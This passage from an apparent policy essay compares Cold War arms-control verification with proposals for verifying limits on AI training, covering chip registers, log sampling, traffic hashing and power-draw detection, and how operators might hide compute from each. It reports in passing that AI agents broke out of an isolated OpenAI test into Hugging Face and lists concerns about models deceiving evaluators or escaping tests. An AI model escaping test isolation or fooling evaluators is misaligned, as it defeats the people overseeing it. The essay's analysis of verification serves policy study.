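Some scholars credit networks of experts for that change. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces the idea of arms control to American strategists and scientists of the 1950s and 1960s, who first persuaded their own government and then passed the idea to Soviet colleagues through conferences and negotiations. His main case is the ABM Treaty. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows the story to the end of the Cold War. Soviet physicists such as Velikhov had worked with Western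 scientists for years, and when Gorbachev came to power they gained direct access to him. Evangelista thinks the centralised Soviet system made this access unusually valuable, because outsiders had few ways to influence policy but an idea the leader accepted could become policy quickly. The seismic stations are good evidence for his view, since a private American group and a well-connected physicist arranged them while the two governments were still arguing.

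Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, the best-known critics of such explanations, argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that the Soviet economy could no longer support the rivalry, and that new ideas won mainly because the old policy had become unaffordable. On this view, the scientists supplied arguments for a retreat that was coming anyway. Inspections cost money and don't relieve an economy by themselves, but the US Senate would hardly have approved missile cuts without them, so a leader who needed the cuts had to accept inspectors. The critics can also point to Marshal Akhromeyev, who announced the new policy in Stockholm even though he was not a follower of Western scientists and later supported the 1991 coup against Gorbachev.

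Evangelista's side can reply that economic decline left several options open. Earlier Soviet leaders also knew that the economy was in trouble, and they did not invite Americans to Semipalatinsk. Jeffrey Checkel takes a middle position in *Ideas and International Political Change* (1997), arguing that Soviet specialists had held the new ideas for years with little effect until a leader went looking for a different policy. This seems the most convincing account of why Gorbachev accepted inspection, since decline gave him a reason to want agreements and people like Velikhov had a method ready to show him.

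A weaker claim is that inspections built trust once they had begun. How much they could do depends on what people mean by trust. Suppose the United States puts p, the probability that the Soviet Union really prefers mutual restraint, at 0.4. If a trustworthy government always passes an inspection and an exploitative one cheats and escapes notice 90% of the time, ten clean inspections raise p to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.66

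But if the inspections are good enough to stop an exploitative government from cheating, it too will pass every inspection, and p stays at 0.4. A clean record then shows that the treaty is working, but it is very little evidence of what the other side would do without the treaty. The Soviet government's agreement to the inspections was stronger evidence, because a government that still hoped to cheat would have found them much harder to accept.

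Inspectors may well have come to trust one another, and that must have helped settle disputes like the one over CargoScan. Any wider effect is hard to separate from the other events of 1988 to 1991, when Soviet forces were leaving Afghanistan and eastern Europe. Whatever trust there was did not last. After the inspections ended, Russia developed a missile that the INF Treaty banned.

Washington had little trust in Moscow when it signed the INF Treaty in 1987, so trust is a poor precondition for inspections between the United States and China. Inspection is harder without political will. The scientists at Semipalatinsk needed Gorbachev's permission, and American and Chinese researchers who wanted to test inspection methods in each other's data centres would need permission from both governments.

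## Checking what AI chips are used for

INF inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring it. Measuring an AI chip would not show what it is used for, because the same chip can both train models and run them. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips are computing without learning the model, data or code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

They would also have to show both that a country uses its declared chips only as it says it does and that it has no large undeclared stock. These are separate tasks, because even perfect monitoring of a declared data centre provides no evidence about chips kept at an undeclared site.

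### Which rules are hardest to check

An agreement might limit how much computing goes into training a model. Inspectors would then have to add up the operations used in training and distinguish it from permitted work on the same chips.

An agreement might instead require developers to test a model before releasing it. Inspectors would mainly worry that a developer would test a safe model and deploy a different one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, then checking that the deployed model has the same weights (the numbers that training produces) as the tested one. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced government. A bigger difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to test for many dangerous abilities, so inspectors might confirm a result that is only weak evidence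 that the model is safe.

A complete halt could be the easiest rule to check on declared chips, even though it sounds like the most demanding. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, the operator can cut the power and the inspectors can confirm that it stays off. But few governments would switch off chips that run useful services, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let companies keep using existing models. Inspectors would then still have to tell training from inference. The hardest rule to check is probably a low limit on training that still allows inference, because inspectors would have to monitor declared chips closely and also search for very small hidden groups of chips.

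### Six layers of verification

The most detailed plan comes from Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper of July 2025 that has not gone through formal peer review. They consider only computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, they describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
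|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | One side may not trust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work, and inspectors re-run samples of the log | The re-runs need a computer that both sides trust |
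| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each government spies on the other | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance, and that using several would catch violations that a single layer missed. If three independent layers each missed 30% of violations, together they would miss fewer than 3%. But the three technical layers all cover only chips that inspectors can access, so inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies to detect a secret data centre.

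The same report warns that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and give too much power to whoever runs it, especially if a device that monitors chips can also switch them off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Finding the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could use a register to track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. That would apply to China's own chip factories too, so Beijing would be opening to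 inspection an industry it has built partly to escape American export controls.

A register would help much less with the millions of chips already sold. It would have to start with the chips each government declared, and inspectors would then look for undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the register recorded every new chip, this search would be necessary only once, when the agreement began. A hidden stock would also shrink as chips failed, because its owner could not easily replace them.

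Inspectors could start counting declared chips right away, according to Scher and Thiergart. They would visit data centres, compare the chips with the register and install cameras to make sure that none left the building. Seals on cabinets would also help, because inspectors could tell if somebody had opened one, even though a seal wouldn't stop a government from doing so. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that revealing tampering is the right standard for AI hardware generally. Equipment that no government could tamper with is probably unattainable, and nuclear inspectors have managed with equipment that reveals tampering.

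Several servers around the world could also estimate where a future chip is by sending it a message and timing its reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres from the server. Real networks are slower than light, which makes the estimate less precise. The method also depends on each chip's internal key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

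### Accounting for chip-hours

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips have been used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and inspectors verify as much of the log as they can. The inspectors then work out whether the unverified hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

The lower the limit on training runs, the more of a data centre's chip use inspectors must verify. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verify 95% of these, 360,000 remain unverified. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, needs about 280,000 chip-hours at full speed. Real training is slower, so a violation might take two months of unverified use instead of one, but inspectors still could not rule one out for long.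 If the limit were 10²⁷, as in two other proposals, the unverified 5% would take about 65 years to reach it.

Inspectors can verify an entry in the log by repeating the work on a computer that both sides trust and checking whether the result matches. For a long training run, they might repeat only a short stretch between two saved copies of the model.

They don't have to repeat everything. If a fraction p of the entries is false and inspectors choose k entries at random, the probability that they pick at least one false entry is

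1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of the entries in a log are false, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false entry. The length of the log makes almost no difference, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion entries as for a million. Inspectors need more checks if false entries are rarer. If only 0.1% are false, they need about 3,000 for the same confidence.

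The probability of detection also rises if inspectors repeat the checks. An operator that used 1% of the 10,000 chips for a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would need about four months at full speed. If inspectors made 300 new checks each month, the operator's chance of escaping detection in all four rounds would be about six in a million.

This calculation assumes that the operator can't predict which entries inspectors will choose and that re-running a false entry always exposes it. If re-running exposed a false entry only half the time, the 95% chance of detection would fall to 78%.

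It also assumes that the log is complete, which is much harder to ensure. With the 300 checks, inspectors will probably catch an operator that disguises 1% of its work in the log, but no number of checks will reveal work that was left out, because inspectors can only sample entries that exist. They therefore need some other way to learn how much work the chips did. They might record the data going in and out, or measure the electricity the chips use.

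### Fingerprinting the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre without showing it to inspectors. Taps on the cables would compute hashes of the data, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data but don't reveal its contents. Inspectors would receive the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where it would be checked and the computations re-run. If the operator had changed its records in the meantime, they would no longer match the hashes.

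The device that does this sits between two parties who distrust each other, and each would suspect the other of having altered its processors. Cankaya and colleagues cite research finding that no single inspection technique can rule out such alterations by a capable government. Their design avoids the problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment. A passive splitter, which divides the light in a fibre-optic cable, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that they receive only hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

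Cankaya and colleagues have tested parts of the design in a software simulation, but they have not built the device, and nobody has tried to defeat a working version. They estimate that an operator could still smuggle out the most data through the answers that a model gives to customers. Re-runs don't match the original answers perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently under different conditions, so the check has to allow small differences. An operator could use that allowance to hide about 0.1 bits of information per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

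Exact re-runs would close most of this gap. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published software that makes the output of a large commercial model exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. If that holds up, DeepSeek will have solved part of the inspectors' problem, though it made the software for its own reasons.

A more basic limitation is that taps at the edge of a data centre don't show what happens inside. An operator could train a forbidden model without sending out any results, and might then use it in the same data centre. Cankaya and colleagues want more taps on the links between the chips, and other checks on how much computing takes place.

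### Checking the log against the power meter

Every operation takes energy, so a power meter should help show whether chips did more work than the operator logged. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements of Nvidia's A100 chip to calculate how much work an operator could hide from such a meter.

The energy an operation uses depends on the format and values of the numbers involved, which makes it hard to detect hidden work from a chip's power use. For the declared work in the main example, each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Inspectors have to allow for the higher figure, so an operator that achieves the lower one can use the remaining 1.09 picojoules per declared operation for hidden work. The most efficient hidden operation uses about 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation can provide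 cover for about 2.14 hidden ones. Inspectors are also unsure how much power the chip uses apart from computing, which leaves room for hidden work equal to another 26% of the chip's capacity.

Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The energy readings then allow hidden work of up to 2.14h + 0.26. The hidden work must also fit into the time left over. Its simpler number format can run twice as fast, so the time allows up to 2(1 − h). The operator can hide no more than the smaller amount:

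hidden work ≤ min[2.14h + 0.26, 2(1 − h)]

The two amounts are equal when h is about 0.42, and the limit is then 1.16. Power readings alone therefore could not rule out hidden work larger than everything the chip could do in its declared format. This worst case may not be achievable. When Kimpson and colleagues ran a cheating schedule on a real chip, it used the same total energy as an honest one and hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

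Inspectors could reduce the limit from 1.16 to about 0.34 by re-running the declared work and measuring the energy it uses. But they would need to know how fast the operator's chip had been running, and no method of finding that out is ready to use. Without that information, re-running the work barely improves on the power readings. The limit falls to 0.07 if the hidden work has to resemble two pieces of a real language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and to 0.059 if inspectors can also narrow down the power used for other things.

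In a large data centre, even 0.059 is a lot of computing. If the figure carried over to 10,000 H100s, which nobody has tested, it would leave room for about 425,000 chip-hours a month. With the chips running at full speed, that would be more than enough for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, but far too little for one of 10²⁷.

### Recognising training by its power use

The pattern of power use may reveal more than the total. A chip used for training updates the model after each batch of data, and the update causes a characteristic dip in the current. When thousands of chips train together, they pause roughly once a second to exchange results, which makes the whole building's power use rise and fall.

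Four studies in 2026 tried to detect training from such signals. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that chips already report about themselves. Collecting these readings adds no overhead, but they pass through the operator's software, which could falsify them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe to the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded ten million samples a second and trained a program to distinguish training, inference and work unrelated to AI.

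In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) described an experiment with a similar probe on an H200, but the program learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considered a single meter for a whole data centre, which would be easier to install and guard. The researchers had no readings from a real data centre, so they simulated them.

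| Signal | Data | Main result | When the operator hid its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip's own readings | Nine types of chip | About 98% accuracy | 43% detection with the hardest disguise |
| H200 current, compared with examples of training | 930 recordings of five seconds each, from 17 AI models and 25 other tasks | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detection for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
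| H200 current, compared with declared work | 23.4 hours of current, with one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged; all 188 hidden episodes caught, typically within three seconds |
| Power of a whole data centre | Simulated five-minute readings | At least 96% detection, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% detection in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

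All four studies included an operator trying to cheat, which is encouraging, but the researchers chose the disguises themselves. In the November experiment the disguises did not adapt to the detector, and Kimpson did not test the type that had worked best in the two earlier studies. A government, by contrast, would have years to practise against a copy of the inspectors' equipment.

Disguises also make training take longer. Those in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment slowed it by between 28% and 69%. The most effective disguise in the data centre simulation added no time per operation, but the model learned less from each one, so in small trials the operator needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. Even an imperfect detector is useful, because an operator that needs two or three times as long gives inspectors more chances to notice and whistleblowers more time to speak up.

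False alarms could become a problem in a large data centre. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of chips that set them off together. Kimpson also stresses that an alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. It would give inspectors a reason to ask questions, as an anomaly does in nuclear inspections, and the cause might be an innocent mistake.

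The November method depends heavily on the original recording of the declared work. If an operator hid some training in that recording, the detector could later miss similar training with no sign that it had failed. Kimpson compares this to checking a nuclear warhead against a template, which works only if the template is genuine. The INF inspectors also needed a genuine reference when they took readings at Soviet missile bases. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later test the detector with work they know to be training, though an easy test may not expose every failure.

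None of this shows that the methods work on frontier AI. Both H200 experiments used a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp's models had 4 to 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Kimpson's had only 168 million. The simulated meter works by detecting a regular rhythm, so other machines with a similar rhythm could set it off, and a training method without a regular rhythm might go undetected.

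### Features built into chips

Chips could do some of the checking. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations and the data it exchanges with other chips. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point but the easiest to defeat, because engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering.

A stronger design would spread thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which lets the chip work only until a licensed allowance runs out. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design seals the AI chip in a protective case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of this second design in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

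Political distrust may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. Beijing would have good reason to suspect that a monitoring feature in an American chip also let Washington spy on China or switch the chip off, and Washington would have the same suspicion about a Chinese chip. External devices are easier for both sides to examine, which is one reason Baker and colleagues include them as separate layers.

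A simpler measure is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, the group needs to send out only about one megabyte a second to serve its customers. Training a model with 100 billion parameters across several groups would normally require exchanging about 200 gigabytes at every step. Each step would take more than two days over the slow link.

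Inspectors could check such a limit without seeing any code. But it would not enforce a low ceiling on training, because a group of 128 H100s could complete 10²⁴ operations on its own in about three months. Completing 10²⁷ operations would take the same group about 250 years.

### What employees know

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and they can reveal hidden data centres as well as false logs. A secret project needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report it. If 50 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one of them did.

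The weak point is the assumption that staff would be independent, since a government would choose loyal people for secret work and watch them closely. An American engineer could go to a journalist or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer who informed a foreign inspector would be in much greater danger. Washington would therefore gain less from such a programme than Beijing, unless China allowed inspectors to interview its staff in private and check later on what had happened to them.

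Baker and colleagues recommend a private channel for reporting only violations of the agreement, so that employees don't have to reveal trade secrets to use it. They also mention that lie detection might improve, but warn that governments could abuse it.

### How soon any of this could work

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 methods of governing AI hardware by how ready they were for use. Governments could already require cloud companies to hand over billing records, which list the chips each customer used and for how long. They could also use power meters to find large clusters of chips. Programs that recognise training were ready for use with operators who cooperate, but needed more work before inspectors could rely on them to catch operators who cheat. Trustworthy counters inside chips did not exist even as prototypes. Ansari concluded that the methods a treaty would need most were the least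 developed.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop monitoring features for chips, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then chipmaking may have spread to more companies and countries, which would make a register harder to maintain.

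External devices could arrive sooner. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their traffic device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A version that two hostile governments would accept would cost far more, mainly because specialists would have to spend a long time trying to break it.

If governments wanted an agreement before the technology was ready, they could give inspectors more access instead. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors on site can often replace devices that don't exist yet. For example, inspectors could stay in a data centre permanently, examine logs and code, and have suspicious chips switched off. But this access is the most likely to reveal secrets, so the transparency-security trade-off would be at its worst in the early years. It would be easier to begin with a pilot project in a data centre that handles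 nothing sensitive.

### What might still escape

Sceptics can object that these methods focus on training, while a finished model can do great harm through inference. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were already trained, so a detector that correctly classified their activity as inference would have given no warning. Scher and Thiergart's best suggestion is to keep the weights of powerful models inside secure data centres and monitor those centres closely. This would require much more from inspectors than watching for large training runs, and it can't work for models that developers have released for anyone to download.

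Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, so the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do for customers. Neither H200 experiment included this kind of training. Kimpson's approach might work better than a detector that looks for typical training, because it checks only whether the work matches the declaration, but the declaration would have to cover everything a company runs on its chips.

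Distributed training is another possible way to evade inspection. Scher and Thiergart expect improved methods to let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together, even if the groups are far apart. Inspectors would then have to monitor many medium-sized data centres instead of a few huge ones. This would be expensive, but they could still do it as long as they knew where the chips were.

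Smaller models are a more serious problem, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones could still work as that number falls, though at a higher cost. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, partly because a small site employs few people and leaves few traces. The sceptics are probably right about this, at least for an agreement meant to last decades. The problem matters less for an agreement that covers only the largest training runs of the next few years, because a site small enough to hide easily would need decades to perform 10²⁷ operations with today's chips.

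## Sharing safety technology with a rival

A government can gain by making its enemy's weapons safer, because an accidental launch would kill its own people. The United States has given such help to the Soviet Union, to Russia and, within narrow limits, to China. Unlike an arms limit, this help doesn't require the enemy to give anything up. But safety technology can reveal how the weapons it protects work, and it can make a rival more willing to deploy its own weapons.

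### Permissive action links

At the end of 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe where allied aircraft were ready to take off with American nuclear bombs. At some of them, only one American sentry stood between the foreign pilots and the bombs. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links or PALs, for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. A higher command holds the code instead of the crew, so a thief or rogue officer who gets hold of the weapon can't use it. The first PALs were little more than combination locks. Engineers later built electronic ones deep inside the warhead, and some disable the weapon after several wrong guesses.

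Kennedy's officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American ones in a public speech at the University of Michigan in December 1962. By later accounts, Americans also raised the idea with Soviet scientists at unofficial meetings. They explained what the locks did and why a nuclear power might want them, but shared no designs.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that whether such help reaches a rival depends on how complicated the technology is. One scientist can explain a simple idea to another in a conversation, but a complex device has to fit the weapon around it, and some of the knowledge needed to build it exists only in engineers' experience. Experts from both countries would have to work closely together, and each side would see things the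 other normally keeps secret. As Hatz summarises the argument, sharing complex safety technology therefore requires a high degree of trust as well as technical cooperation.

The 1962 speech fits this explanation. McNaughton did not need to trust anyone in Moscow, because Soviet engineers could design a lock for their own warheads without learning anything about American ones. The Soviet Union later used coded locks, but its leaders already wanted tight control over nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say how much the American hint contributed.

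### Nunn-Lugar and the Russian laboratories

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left long-range nuclear weapons in four new countries, along with large, poorly secured stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium. That December, President George H. W. Bush signed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Annual spending stayed near that level for two decades and totaled more than $8 billion.

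By 2012 the programme had helped deactivate about 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 land-based long-range missiles and more than 30 missile submarines. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. The programme was not responsible for all of this, because START required many of the cuts anyway. Still, Russia and its neighbours could hardly have paid for the work so soon by themselves.

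The two countries' weapons laboratories also began working together. Their directors exchanged visits in early 1992. From 1994, American and Russian scientists installed detectors, cameras and computerised inventories at Russian nuclear sites so that guards would notice if someone took plutonium out. Some of the scientists already knew each other from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

This was much more complex than describing a lock, and Ding attributes its success to greater trust. Russia's need for money, the obvious alternative explanation, doesn't account for why cooperation went further at some sites than at others. Russia readily accepted reinforced rail cars and protective blankets for moving warheads, from which the Americans could learn little about the warheads themselves, but it kept American staff out of its warhead assembly plants. It needed money about as much in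 both cases, but admitting Americans to the plants would have put far more secrets at risk.

The cooperation ended when trust broke down. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia told the United States that it would no longer accept American help at most of its nuclear sites.

### China's request

Siegfried Hecker recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn from the United States. Hecker directed the Los Alamos laboratory when it began exchanges with Chinese weapons laboratories in the mid-1990s. The scientists worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated a complete system for doing so in Beijing.

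During the same decade, China asked for help with permissive action links, and the Clinton administration refused. International law did not forbid this kind of help, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear power. But by then the best locks were part of the warhead, and helping China install them might have meant discussing how both countries' warheads worked. American officials already suspected China of stealing warhead designs. In 1999 a congressional committee publicly accused it of doing so, and the laboratory exchanges ended.

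A country that accepted a foreign lock for its nuclear weapons would also worry, because it could not rule out that the maker had left a way to disable them.

China is probably the best case for Ding's theory, because the United States shared inventory methods with it but refused to share locks in the same few years. But so few cases can't show how much trust is needed. A researcher might also measure trust by whether the countries cooperated, which would make the theory true by definition.

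The United States and China later resumed cooperation on the less sensitive subject of nuclear security. In 2011 they agreed to build a nuclear security centre outside Beijing, which opened in 2016. Stanford University also worked with Chinese experts between 2014 and 2020 on problems such as nuclear terrorism, as Brandt and Hecker describe in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (2023).

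### What an exchange about AI would reveal

Sharing some kinds of AI safety work gives away much more than sharing others, though most discussions of AI cooperation treat safety as one subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research by whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from an international meeting of scientists, also lists risk-management standards and some risk evaluations as work that competitors could share while giving up little.

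Ding's distinction suggests splitting each kind of exchange into what one side could simply explain and what would need closer cooperation.

| Exchange | What one side could explain | What closer cooperation might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | How to keep a model from escaping a test or noticing that it is in one | Weapons knowledge in the questions, and what the best models can do |
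| Incident reports | What went wrong and how to recognise it | Weaknesses that nobody has repaired, and how the company trains its models |
| Safeguards against misuse | Screening users' requests, or leaving dangerous material out of training data | How to get past the filters |
| Security of model files | General rules, such as requiring two people to approve any copy | Where the files are and who has access to them |
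| Methods of aligning models (making them act as intended) | Research findings and known failures | Training methods that also make models more capable |

Evaluation methods look like the easiest safety technology to share first. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI thought was isolated, and an account of how the isolation failed would help any developer that runs similar tests. Tests for biological or nuclear weapons skills are riskier to share. Bucknall and colleagues warn that they involve national security information that could leak to the other side. Someone who reads a good question about making a pathogen more dangerous may learn what to try. A rival that had seen a test could also train a model to pass it, which would make the test useless.

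Incident reports are harder to share without revealing secrets because the useful details are often the sensitive ones. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says an incident channel's lifespan will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The two governments could start by exchanging reports on weaknesses that developers have already fixed. These reports would come too late to help in an emergency, but they would let each side learn from the other's mistakes.

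The United States has a direct interest in better Chinese safeguards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His remedy was for American companies to stay ahead. The United States could also help Chinese companies prevent misuse, though American methods might not suit them. An American company can screen requests because its model runs on computers it controls, but anyone who downloads a Chinese model can run it without that screening. Chinese developers would therefore get more from research on keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model.

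The Nunn-Lugar precedent fits worst for the security of model files. The United States paid for fences around Russian plutonium because it feared thieves and terrorists, and it had no plans to steal the plutonium itself. But the United States and China each have reason to see the other as one of the most likely thieves of their AI models. Neither would show the other how it protects its models, and either might prefer its rival's files to stay easy to steal or sabotage. Both want to keep criminals out, and general security standards would help with that.

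Hatz mentions a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI". Such a lock might prevent a powerful model from running, or from using certain abilities, until authorised people approved. Telling a rival about the idea would be as easy as it was in 1962, but building the lock would be harder, because someone who has copied a model's files can try to remove any restriction in the software. A stronger lock would probably have to be built into the chip, and Beijing would have good reason to fear an American chip that needs permission to work.

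### When safety work makes models more capable

The most serious objection to sharing safety technology concerns alignment methods, which can also make a rival's models better. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017, partly to make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI later used it to create ChatGPT from a program that continued text. A Chinese company that learned to make its agents follow instructions more reliably would have safer agents, but it could also sell more of them or supply them to the army.

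People may also use AI systems more widely if the systems are safer. If a technique halves accidents per agent and a company then runs twice as many agents, the total number of accidents doesn't change. Locks on nuclear weapons raised a similar problem, since a government with good locks may feel safe giving weapons to more military units.

Bucknall and colleagues reply that the risk depends on the area of cooperation. An account of how a test environment failed, for instance, does little to improve a model. This answers people who oppose all cooperation, but not those who object only to sharing alignment methods. Another reply is that researchers already publish much of their alignment work, so a rival can read it. If so, an official exchange would add little unless it included unpublished work, which is also the work most likely to help a competitor.

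Whether to share an unpublished method then depends on what a government fears most. One that mainly fears losing the race would keep the method secret, but one that thinks a badly aligned Chinese system could escape and harm Americans might share it even if that narrowed the American lead. The decision to give McNaughton's speech was easier because a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

### The exchange on testing

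In his New York speech on 10 November 2026, Bessent said the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" with China, The Straits Times reported. The exchange would be part of the new official dialogue on AI. Neither government has published an agreement on which tests to share.

The United States and China worry about some of the same problems. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a national standards committee wrote, warns about models that deceive evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. The technology analyst Poe Zhao, interviewed in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* in The Indian Express, points out that the framework is only guidance. Chinese regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms, but the rules don't give independent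 evaluators continuing access to a model during development. American law doesn't either, although Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access.

As a modest first exchange, American and Chinese testers could examine the same downloadable Chinese model, then compare their methods and results. American, British and Singaporean government institutes did something similar in 2024 with a model from Meta. Neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model, and differences in the results would show where the methods disagree. The two sides would still have to leave out the weapons tests. The exchange would become more sensitive if Beijing asked for equal access to American models, since the leading American companies do not release theirs for download.

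### Pugwash and the unofficial dialogues

Scientists can begin such work before their governments agree on anything. The model is Pugwash, a series of conferences named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in July 1957. Participants came as individuals and spoke in private, so they could explore an idea without committing their governments to it. Many also advised those governments and could pass the ideas on to them.

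At the 1964 Pugwash conference in India, two Americans, the engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet participants were not persuaded at first, and in 1967 the Soviet premier still told President Johnson that defending one's people was plainly right. The two governments did not limit missile defences until 1972. Pugwash probably helped Soviet scientists understand the argument, but the growing cost of the missile race gave both governments a reason to accept it.

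China's part in Pugwash was much smaller. A Chinese physicist attended the first conference, but Chinese scientists stopped coming after 1960 and did not return until the mid-1980s.

The closest AI equivalent is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants recalled Cold War scientific cooperation and proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping design weapons of mass destruction. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019.

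These scientists can discuss what to test for, but many of the methods and incident records now belong to companies. A professor can't explain how OpenAI isolates its agents unless OpenAI has told her. An unofficial dialogue on testing would therefore need engineers from the companies. Their employers and governments would have to agree in advance on what the engineers could discuss.

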